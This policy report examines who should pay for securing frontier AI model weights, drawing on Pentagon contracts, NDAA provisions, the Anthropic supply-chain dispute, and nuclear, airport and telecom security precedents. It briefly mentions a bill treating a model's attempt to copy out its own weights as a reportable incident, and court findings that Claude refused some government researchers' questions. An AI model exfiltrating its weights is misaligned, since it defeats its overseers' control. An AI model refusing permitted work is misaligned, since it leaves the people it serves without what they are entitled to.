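In 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million and gave the department access to commercial AI, including language models, software agents and cloud infrastructure, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

The Pentagon can spend at most $200 million under each contract. It commits money as it orders work, so it may never reach that limit. Even if it spent the full amount on cost-reimbursed work, and the developer added 15% for security as in the example, only about $26 million of each contract would go towards security. The four contracts together would provide about $104 million, far too little to pay for SL5 if SL5 costs anything like Ladish's guess of a third of a company's budget.

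In May 2026, the Pentagon announced further agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". A model on one of these networks may be much better protected than the same model on its developer's own servers.

Securing the copy on a classified network does little to protect the original, because the weights are the same in every copy. A foreign state that cannot get into the classified network can try to steal them from the developer's data centre instead. If the developer's main systems stay at SL3, that theft is no harder than before.

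The developer may still learn from the work. Engineers who have adapted a model to an isolated network know more about how to isolate the developer's main network, and a cloud company could reuse a secure design for commercial customers. But neither company has to apply these lessons elsewhere unless the contract requires it. The Pentagon could, for example, require the same access controls everywhere a company stores the weights of a model it sells to the department. The company would have to spend much more, and it might refuse unless the department paid a higher price.

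### The security framework in the 2026 defence act

Congress has already told the Pentagon to attach security requirements to its AI contracts. The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy and authorises spending, but separate appropriations acts provide the money. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires.

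The framework must cover insider threats, supply chains, tampering and theft. Its requirements should become stricter as the danger from theft or tampering increases, and it must give priority to the most capable systems. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. This resembles RAND's standard for SL5, but RAND refers to the most sensitive classified material, and many national security systems hold nothing so valuable. The Pentagon must then require contractors to comply, by changing its procurement rules or taking a similar step.

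Section 1513 sets no deadline for any of this. It requires only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. By contrast, Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its own AI systems (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). In July 2026, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) still treated the contractor framework as work to be done.

The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security against slower AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to lean towards speed. They point to a memo of 9 January in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" and accepted greater risks from imperfect alignment (the match between what an AI does and what people want from it) to move faster. The memo does not settle how strict the security rules will be, but officials who want strict ones will have to argue against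 the secretary's priorities.

The section applies only to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. If a developer supplies its model through a cloud company that holds the contract, the cloud company clearly has to comply, but the developer may not have to. The section may also not cover the newest models, because it applies to systems that the Pentagon has acquired, and a company may use a model internally for months before selling it to anyone.

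For systems that the section covers, the definition includes the weights, the source code, the training data and the methods behind the model. The Pentagon could use this broad wording to demand protection at the developer's own sites as well as on the classified network. But Congress also asked for rules "narrowly tailored" to the technology concerned, so companies could argue that the rules should apply only to the government's copy of the model.

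Congress provided no money in section 1513 for companies to meet the requirements, but it told the Pentagon to identify "resource requirements and funding mechanisms" in its plan. The department could use that plan to propose reimbursing companies for the most expensive measures, or it could expect them to include the cost in their prices.

### What ordinary defence suppliers pay

Congress wants the framework to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking its suppliers. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* describes it as a unified assessment for contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data. The Pentagon announced the scheme in 2019 but did not complete the rules until autumn 2025, so a framework without a deadline might also take years.

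CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, a supplier checks its own compliance with 15 basic measures each year. Level 2 has 110 measures, and many suppliers need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 measures against sophisticated attackers, and government specialists assess compliance.

When the Pentagon published the scheme's rules in 2024, it estimated that an outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a little over $100,000 per three-year cycle. That figure excludes the cost of installing the 110 measures, because earlier contracts already required them. For Level 3, the Pentagon expected a larger company to spend about $21 million on initial engineering and about $4 million a year afterwards.

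The supplier pays for the security first. A company with cost-reimbursement contracts can then charge part of the cost to the government as overhead. One with fixed-price contracts has to raise its next bid or accept a lower profit. The NSA's free services for defence contractors reduce the cost slightly. A small supplier that does little defence work may decide that certification costs more than the contracts are worth and leave the defence market.

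A frontier developer could easily afford CMMC Level 3. If it earned $40 million a year in profit from defence contracts, it would willingly spend $21 million at the start and $4 million a year to keep them, but it would not spend $3 billion on SL5 to do so. CMMC is therefore a good precedent for making companies pay for moderate security, but a poor one for SL5.

CMMC protects government information that a supplier holds, but model weights belong to the developer. A laboratory could be fully certified for the network that holds its Pentagon documents while keeping its weights on another network that the assessors never examined. The AI framework would have to extend the assessment to the weights to prevent this.

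### What the 2027 act may add

Congress had not passed the defence act for fiscal year 2027 by mid-November 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and a plan to deploy new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee's version would prepare the Pentagon to use AI agents throughout its work, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Both versions contain measures to promote competition among AI suppliers, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

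These provisions concern how the Pentagon buys and uses AI, and none provides money to protect developers' model weights. The incident programme might reveal attacks on the models the department uses, but it would not fund measures to prevent them.

Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain, because Democrats won control of both chambers for the next Congress and the parties have not agreed on total defence spending. It also describes a growing risk that Congress will fund the Pentagon for the whole year through a continuing resolution. Such a resolution generally keeps spending at existing levels and restricts new programmes, so any new security payments to AI companies would have to wait.

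A separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would give the government much more information about its suppliers' security. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies that have, or are seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that has.

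These contractors would have to report:

- their security measures, including how they vet staff and prevent the theft of weights
- who has access to the weights
- known or suspected thefts, sabotage and other serious incidents.

They would recertify the information at least every 90 days and report the most dangerous incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours. Gillibrand had proposed a similar duty in June in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Its reportable incidents include credible evidence of an attempted theft, and cases in which a model tries to copy out its own weights.

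Neither the reports nor the accompanying voluntary guidance would require a company to reach a particular level of security. The reports could still give officials some of the missing figures on attempted thefts and companies' defences, although they would leave out any theft a company never noticed. A company might also improve its defences before it had to describe them to its customer.

### How Anthropic lost its largest government customer's trust

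The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly a lab can lose money from a defence contract. They disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, not about how well the company secured it.

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that negotiations broke down. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. The decision allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, so Anthropic could also lose business from other companies.

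Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court. A federal court in California ruled first, on 27 August, on the use of section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a sensitive military system. According to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), the judge found no meaningful threat from Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The court permanently blocked that designation.

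On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on two incidents. Researchers at a government agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths.

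The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority still considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the act required, but judged the error harmless. It found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, like the other law, required malicious intent.

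The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all Anthropic-related activities, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Contractors do not have to remove Claude unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

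On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, calling the designation politically motivated. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018. By then, the two sides had announced no settlement, and the FASCSA designation remained in force.

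### The danger of relying on one buyer

A company still needs security after its defence contract ends. Guards, isolated networks and specialist staff cost money every year, and a foreign state has as much reason to steal a model after the Pentagon stops buying it. In the overhead example, losing the government's $60 million would leave a gap of only 2% in the $3 billion security budget. If defence work had paid for half that budget, the developer would have to replace $1.5 billion or cut some of its protection.

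Excluding a lab from defence contracts also weakens the government's influence over it. If Anthropic has no contract with the Pentagon, section 1513 places no duties on it, however dangerous the theft of its models would be. The former officials note that the Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Officials could therefore want the strongest possible protection for a model while refusing to do business with its developer.

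The D.C. Circuit's ruling might make it easier for the Pentagon to punish weak security. If a company's own restrictions can make it a supply chain risk, poor protection against foreign sabotage seems at least as strong a reason to exclude it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could let the government use a power traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose terms conflict with its needs. The threat would matter most to companies that depend heavily on defence sales, and a developer with few such sales could more easily accept exclusion than pay for SL5.

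A developer that expects disputes over military use also has reason to avoid expensive defences that only the Pentagon would help pay for. The government could reduce the risk of a dispute cutting off this funding by paying for security under a separate agreement with its own term and notice period. A disagreement over how the military uses a model would then not immediately end the payments for securing it.

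## Nuclear plants and airports: how the duty to protect was divided

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to set security standards for AI contractors, but nobody has decided which attackers a developer must be able to stop itself and which the government should handle. The United States made that decision long ago for nuclear plants and airports. A nuclear plant's owner must be able to defeat an attacker of defined strength at its own expense, and the government handles anything stronger. At airports, the government took over passenger screening and charges travellers a fee for it.

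### Why a reactor's owner need not stop a foreign enemy

In 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He argued that the risk of attack between 1970 and 2011, when the reactors would be running, mattered more than the risk in 1967.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, refused to consider the danger and adopted a general rule to that effect in September 1967. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over licensing. Its *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* does not require applicants to provide protection specifically against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, which can be "a foreign government or other person". The NRC's *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts* uses the same phrase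 and gives the same exemption to applicants using a newer licensing process.

Siegel sued and lost in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1968). According to the opinion, the Commission reasoned that a private company cannot predict what form an enemy attack will take, or design a plant to withstand it. The country has traditionally left defense against such attacks to the military, so that all citizens share the burden, and much of the relevant information was secret. The court added that an owner should have to show that its plant was safe from the owner's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not that it was invulnerable to a foreign state. The court also accepted the Commission's view that a stricter rule would have ended civilian nuclear power.

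The exemption is in-kind support. Taxpayers pay for the armed forces that would defend Turkey Point, but the plant's owner receives no money.

### The attacker an owner has to defeat

In 1977, the NRC defined the "design basis threat", an attacker that every plant had to be able to stop. The definition covers the attacker's characteristics, equipment and tactics, and the NRC keeps the details secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) describes how the NRC expanded it over the next 30 years.

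| Attack | Who has to stop it | Rule dates from |
|---|---|---|
| People with hand-held weapons and perhaps inside information | Owner | 1977 |
| A vehicle carrying attackers or a bomb | Owner | 1994 |
| Several teams at once, suicide attackers, boats carrying bombs, hackers | Owner | 2007 |
| An airliner flown into the plant | Federal government, while the owner limits the damage | 2007 |
| Bombs or missiles from a foreign state | Federal government | 1967 |

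The 1994 change followed an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center. Owners argued that the enemy exemption excused them from preparing for vehicle bombs. The NRC disagreed because companies can build vehicle barriers, though not missile defences. After September 2001, the NRC secretly ordered many more improvements before publishing the broader rule in 2007.

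The 2007 rule covers attackers against whom a private security force "can reasonably be expected to defend", whoever sent them. If a foreign government sent a small armed team that fell within the rule's defined threat, the plant's owner would have to stop it. The limit of the owner's duty therefore depends mainly on what attackers can do rather than who they are, much like RAND's security levels.

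The NRC is not allowed to consider cost when it decides what protection is "adequate", although adequate protection can leave some risk. It can weigh cost when it requires protection beyond that level. It treated the 1994 vehicle barriers as extra protection and compared their costs with their benefits.

Nuclear plant owners pay for their guards and barriers, and their fees cover most of the cost of the NRC's inspections. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has said owners spent more than $2 billion on additional security in roughly the decade after 2001. The institute had a reason to emphasise its members' spending, but even its figure is only a little over $30 million per site across about 60 sites. A utility whose prices are set by a state regulator can often recover such costs from its customers. AI developers have no regulated prices that would let them do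 the same, and SL5 might cost them billions.

### Who should stop a hijacked airliner

The NRC left air attacks out of the 2007 rule, although the danger was not new. Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* recounts how three hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into the nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in November 1972. After the attacks of 2001, campaigners asked the NRC to require plant owners to build "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams and cables around the most important structures. The NRC refused, and two campaign groups and the State of New York took it to court.

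In 2009, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC by two votes to one. The majority compared an airliner to a missile. Private guards can fight people who drive through a gate, but they don't have the anti-aircraft weapons needed to stop a plane. The majority also accepted that the public had adequate protection, because other federal agencies were working to prevent hijackings and plant owners had prepared to limit the damage from a crash.

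The dissenting judge, Sidney Thomas, agreed with the test of what a private force could reasonably do, but not with the conclusion about aircraft. The NRC said its own studies had found that a dangerous release of radiation was unlikely. Thomas replied that every study in the record before the court had found that some plants might not survive being hit by an airliner. His objection applies whenever a government divides the duty to protect between itself and a private company. The government can reasonably decide that a threat is too great for the company, but it still has to show that somebody else can deal with it.

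In *Manning Madness*, a personal blog post, Devanney proposes a larger role for the government. It would defend nuclear plants against all terrorist organisations, and owners would provide only the ordinary security found at large chemical plants and dams. This would reduce owners' costs, but also remove much of their reason to design plants that are cheap to defend.

### What the mock attacks found

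The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks regularly since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Before September 2001, it tested each plant about once every eight years. It now does so every three years, simulating a tougher attacker.

Each inspection involves two weeks at the plant. In the first week, inspectors study the defences for weaknesses, helped by members of the military's special operations forces. They then write the attack scenarios, and a mock attack team has about two weeks to rehearse. In the second week at the plant, the team tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use laser equipment and blank ammunition, and a separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

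Plants defended themselves effectively in 30 of the 33 exercises completed in 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. One result was marginal and two were failures. The NRC rated all eight failures between 2018 and 2025 as having very low security significance. That is surprising for exercises in which the attackers could destroy a complete set of targets, but the details are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the rating was justified.

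In 2025, only 26 cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 findings at nuclear plants. The NRC expects fewer cybersecurity findings as the plants' programmes mature. Nearly all the plants' findings were minor, but they suggest that an industry with decades of experience in guarding buildings can still have trouble securing its computers, which is the harder task for an AI lab.

Since owners pay for security, they benefit if the NRC makes the tests or the rules less demanding. In July 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to end NRC-led mock attacks and let owners run their own. In April 2026, the commissioners approved a plan to cut spending on security inspections by about half, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Owners will help write the scenarios, which the NRC will still approve. After 2028,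 the NRC plans to watch a single exercise run by the owner instead of running its own.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and warns of conflicts of interest. The group is a long-standing critic of the NRC, but the NRC's own staff partly support its concern. They list three safeguards against such conflicts in NRC-led exercises: an independent attack team, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. None applies when the NRC observes an exercise run by an owner. But the attack teams were never fully separate from the industry, since the Nuclear Energy Institute manages one team, and two plant owners manage the other. NRC staff also say that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that are hard to find in written plans.

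A second change would loosen the security rules themselves. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many detailed requirements with broader performance goals. It estimates this would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. That is roughly $1 million a year for each plant site, though some of the savings would go to other facilities. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists says the clear aim is to save owners money. The final rule is due on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

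Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear rules. They found that oversight bodies created these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The regimes left more gaps when any of four elements was weak: the regulator's capacity, the requirements, the checks on compliance or the enforcement. The nuclear regime has had all four, including the power to shut down a plant. The 2026 changes reduce the checks first, which would make it harder to notice if the looser requirements weakened protection.

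### Why the government took over airport screening

Before September 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening their passengers, and they hired contractors to do it. The pay was poor, and in 2000 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that annual turnover among screeners exceeded 100% at many large airports. Screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects that government testers carried in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and they did worse still as the tests became more realistic.

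Like the AI developers in the earlier examples, airlines had too little reason to pay for better screening. An airline would not bear all the losses a hijacking caused people on the ground, and a hijacker it stopped could board another airline's plane.

Congress responded with the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which became law on 19 November 2001. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave the agency a year to replace the contractors with federal screeners. The TSA hired more than 50,000 people and applied the same procedures to every airline's passengers, so an airline could no longer save money by screening less carefully than its competitors.

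Passengers, airlines and taxpayers shared the cost:

- Passengers at first paid $2.50 per flight, up to $5 for a one-way trip. Since July 2014, they have paid $5.60 for each one-way trip.
- Airlines paid a separate charge until 2014. The law limited it to what they had spent on screening in 2000. They put that at about $319 million, while the GAO's central estimate was $448 million.
- Taxpayers cover the rest. In 2024, the TSA cost more than $10 billion and the passenger fee raised more than $4 billion. Congress used over $1 billion of the fee to reduce the general budget deficit, so passengers paid for security with money that didn't all go to security.

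The airline charge shows how hard it is to make companies keep paying what they spent on security before a government took it over. Companies have a reason to report low past spending, and the figure is difficult to check afterwards.

Relying on the federal budget also has risks. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, TSA screeners had to work without pay. The NRC paused its routine security inspections, but guards at nuclear plants stayed at work because the plants' owners were paying them.

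### Whether federal screeners do better

Federal screeners have done badly in covert tests. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got fake bombs or weapons past them in 67 of 70 attempts, and in 2017 that screeners had failed about 80% of the time in a new round of tests. These results show that a government can take over a service and pay for it and still not know how to do it well. They don't prove that screening got worse after 2001, because the 1987 tests used different objects and methods.

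The *security force* page of POWER, an energy trade magazine, contrasts TSA screeners with nuclear guards, who failed only one of 23 mock attacks in 2014. But the guards knew an attack was coming that week, while the screeners had to find a few testers among thousands of ordinary travellers without warning. A lab's defenders are in a position similar to the screeners', since a spy's activity may look like an employee's normal work.

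About 20 airports, including San Francisco's, use private screeners under federal supervision. The TSA chooses and pays the contractors and sets the procedures, and the contractors must offer pay and benefits at least as good as the TSA's. USA Today reported in 2007 that San Francisco's private screeners had missed about 20% of fake bombs in covert tests, while federal screeners had missed about 75% at Los Angeles and 60% at Chicago O'Hare.

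The gap is large, but the comparison covers only three airports. In a wider comparison in 2012, GAO found that private screeners did slightly better than the national average on some measures and slightly worse on others. Some earlier tests at San Francisco were also unreliable, because federal investigators found that in 2003 and 2004 TSA and contractor staff had followed undercover testers around the airport and warned screeners that the testers were coming. A government that pays for security therefore needs independent tests, whether it employs the guards itself or hires a contractor.

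### Where the line could fall for AI developers

Under the nuclear model, a government could specify which attackers a developer must stop at its own expense, and pay only for protection beyond that. RAND's security levels could mark the dividing line.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would need to spend $1 billion to reach SL4 and $3 billion to reach SL5. If the government required every developer to pay for SL4, it would pay the remaining $2 billion to reach SL5. This may not minimize public spending. In the earlier example, a subsidy slightly above $1.5 billion was enough, so the government would be spending almost $500 million more. In return, it would have a fixed rule that it could apply to every company without estimating each one's potential losses.

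A line based on what a private force can reasonably do would probably fall somewhere between SL3 and SL5. Large companies can afford SL3, and RAND thought SL5 would probably need government help. Officials would also have to move the line as attack methods spread, because a criminal group may be able to carry out in a few years an operation that only a state can carry out today. The NRC made its largest changes to the design basis threat only after major attacks.

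The airport model would go further. A federal security service could guard every leading lab to the same standard and charge developers a fee, perhaps based on their computing power. No lab would then fall behind by being the only one to pay for security. But airport screeners work at a checkpoint, separate from the airline's business, while people guarding model weights would have to work inside the lab's systems and control what its researchers could do.

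### What a reactor does not have in common with model weights

The enemy exemption makes sense because the armed forces already defend American territory. Radar can detect a bomber approaching Turkey Point, and the air force can intercept it. But no part of the military automatically defends a private company's network. Hackers working for a foreign government can reach a lab through ordinary servers in several countries, and the lab may never notice. Governments usually respond to spying with criminal charges, sanctions or expulsions, often long after the theft. If the law only excused developers from defending against states, nobody would be responsible for stopping the most capable attackers. The exemption would also need to name an agency to take over the duty and give it the people and access it needs.

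A developer also can't easily tell whether an intruder is its responsibility or the government's. Guards can see whether they face a few people with rifles or an aircraft, but a state may start with the same phishing email a criminal would use, so the company would have to respond before it knew who was attacking. The NRC's solution would help here too, because the developer would have to stop any attack within the defined level of ability, even one by a state. After a successful theft, the developer and the government could still dispute which of them should have prevented it.

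Damage to a reactor happens in one place, where emergency crews can try to contain it. This is partly why the Ninth Circuit could accept measures that only limit the effects of a plane crash. An AI developer, however, can do little to limit the harm once someone has copied its model weights.

A closer comparison is with two American factories that process highly enriched uranium and other material usable in weapons. They must protect it against theft as well as sabotage, and they keep detailed accounts of how much they hold, so a careful count could reveal a theft. An AI developer has no such check, because a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place.

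## Paying telephone companies to remove Chinese equipment

A law requiring SL5 could leave AI developers with data centres that were legal when they opened but no longer comply. American telephone companies faced a similar problem in 2020, when the government ordered many of them to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress created a fund to pay for replacements, but it began with less than two-fifths of the money the telephone companies needed, and more than half of the replacement projects were still unfinished in June 2026.

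### From a spending ban to a removal order

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks, acted first. In November 2019, it banned carriers from using money from its Universal Service Fund to buy or maintain equipment from companies it considered a threat to national security. The fund subsidises service in places that are expensive to reach, and rural carriers were the main American buyers of Huawei's cheap equipment. The ban didn't require carriers to remove equipment they already had.

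Congress went further with the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law on 12 March 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act requires the FCC to list dangerous equipment and to run a programme, usually called "rip and replace", that reimburses carriers for replacing it. In December 2020, the FCC ordered carriers that receive universal service subsidies to remove the listed equipment. Carriers that join the reimbursement programme must also remove all their Huawei and ZTE equipment.

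The act originally covered carriers with up to 2 million customers. Congress raised the limit to 10 million in December 2020, when it provided the first $1.9 billion, but carriers within the old limit still had priority for the money. The new limit still excluded the national carriers, which could best afford to replace the equipment themselves. The programme also supports some organisations that are not telephone companies, including a university, school districts and a company that provides internet access on aircraft.

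### How a carrier gets paid

1. The carrier applies with an estimate of the cost. It can use prices from an FCC catalogue, or its own figures with supporting documents.
2. The FCC approves the estimate if it is reasonable and sets aside money for the carrier.
3. The carrier submits invoices for the work. FCC staff and the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which administers the fund, compare them with the catalogue and ask for any missing evidence.
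4. The carrier reports its progress every 90 days and its spending twice a year.
5. Within 10 days of its deadline, the carrier certifies whether it has removed, replaced and disposed of all the equipment.
6. Ernst & Young checks that the carrier actually paid its bills, and the FCC closes the project.

The FCC reimburses carriers only for costs "reasonably incurred". According to the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), reviewers consider whether replacing the equipment normally involves the cost, what the alternatives would have cost, and how the new equipment's capabilities compare with the old equipment's. These checks help prevent carriers from upgrading their networks at public expense. An AI security fund would need similar checks, because a new data centre usually has faster chips as well as better protection, but nobody could yet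 write a reliable price catalogue for SL5.

A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem after a warning must repay everything it received. The FCC can also exclude it from universal service subsidies, which would be a severe penalty for a rural carrier.

Checking invoices this closely takes a lot of work. By 29 May 2026, the programme had received 57,743 claims and approved $1.49 billion, or about $26,000 per claim received. Reviews took two to three weeks on average in early 2026, so the checks don't explain most of the programme's delays.

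### What happened when the money ran short

| Date | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Congress provided the first money | $1.9 billion |
| July 2022 | The FCC approved the smaller carriers' applications but could fund only part of each | 39.5% of each carrier's approved estimate |
| December 2024 | Congress let the FCC borrow from the Treasury | Up to $3.08 billion |
| April 2025 | The FCC raised the smaller carriers' funding | 100% of approved estimates |
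| April 2025 | The FCC gave the remaining money to a larger carrier, Level 3, which it had previously turned down for lack of funds | 29.79% of its approved estimates |

The loan brought the total to $4.98 billion, which matched the cost estimates the FCC had found reasonable. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, after a radio frequency auction raised $3.572 billion in winning bids, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Auction proceeds normally go to the Treasury, so the public still bore the cost, but Congress didn't have to find the money in its annual budget.

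Because of the shortfall, a small carrier with an approved estimate of $10 million could expect only $3.95 million and had to find the other $6.05 million itself. It had to obtain its first payment within a year of approval and finish the whole project within a year of that payment. If it left the programme, it still had to remove the equipment to keep its universal service subsidies.

Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, warned in 2024 that almost 40% of the providers in the programme could not afford to replace their equipment without more money. She also said that several might have to shut down, which could leave some areas without service, according to techyes' *Fcc huawei zte rip and replace funding isps*. Rosenworcel was asking for more money, but the programme's slow progress supported her case. In January 2024, about 18 months after the approvals, the FCC reported that only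 five participants had finished.

The programme as a whole never ran out of cash, since the $1.49 billion it had approved by May 2026 was less than the $1.9 billion Congress had initially provided. The shortfall probably caused delay because each carrier had its own funding limit, and signing contracts for a whole network was risky with less than 40% of the money guaranteed.

The FCC could have funded fewer carriers in full instead of paying each the same share of its costs. Equal shares seemed fair, but a partly replaced network can still contain equipment that a foreign state could use. A government with too little money for AI security would face a harder version of this choice. Paying 40% of the cost of SL5 at five labs might leave all five vulnerable, while paying the full cost at two would leave the other three as easier targets.

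### Late deliveries and repeated extensions

Full funding in 2025 gave most carriers a new deadline of 8 May 2026. By mid-June, they had certified 53 of the 126 smaller-carrier projects as complete. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares this with 13 in the December 2025 report, but the outlet's earlier articles say those 13 had started the close-out process. The comparable number in June was 22, so progress was probably slower than a rise from 13 to 53.

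Viaero Wireless, a carrier based in Colorado, accounts for 22 of the 126 projects, so delays at this one company can noticeably affect the completion rate.

The FCC granted 26 companies more time on 1 May. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that half cited late supplies, seven cited permits and three cited the weather. The other four could not get into customers' homes or were waiting for payments that the FCC had suspended during audits. One company in Alaska had to bring materials by barge and then helicopter because no roads reached its sites.

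AI has contributed to the delays. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Viaero could not get enough power distribution units, which the company said were scarce because of demand from data centres. Viaero's petition also described a shortage of qualified tower crews. A programme to secure several AI labs at once could face the same shortages, even if fully funded.

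In the May order, the FCC said it expected that no further extensions would be needed. But it granted four more in June, including one to Eltopia Communications, which said that late reimbursement was holding up a shipment of new equipment (Neenan (2026), in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). It granted another four in September. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) shows that one of these companies had already received an extension in May and now had until March 2027, while most other unfinished carriers had until 8 November 2026. The FCC approved 14 more requests in October (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*).

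In March, the FCC refused two extension requests because the applicants hadn't given enough detail, although they could apply again. One applicant, a Texas school district, had cited a global shortage of memory chips without explaining how it prevented the district from finishing (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026)).

Counting finished projects understates the security benefit, because some carriers removed the Chinese equipment before they had installed all the replacements. In May, Advantage Cellular had removed all its covered equipment and was waiting for three replacement pieces, but Viaero expected to have Huawei equipment on its towers until the end of 2026.

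### What audits and inspections found

The FCC says that fewer than 0.1% of the programme's payments have been improper. This figure measures whether payments followed the rules, not whether networks became safer. The FCC's inspector general does not appear to have published a separate audit of the programme. In January 2026, FCC OIG (2026) listed 39 open recommendations from its audits and reviews. None names the programme, though the list describes some sensitive recommendations only in general terms. The FCC says, however, that it tightened its checks on carriers partly because of the inspector general's recommendations.

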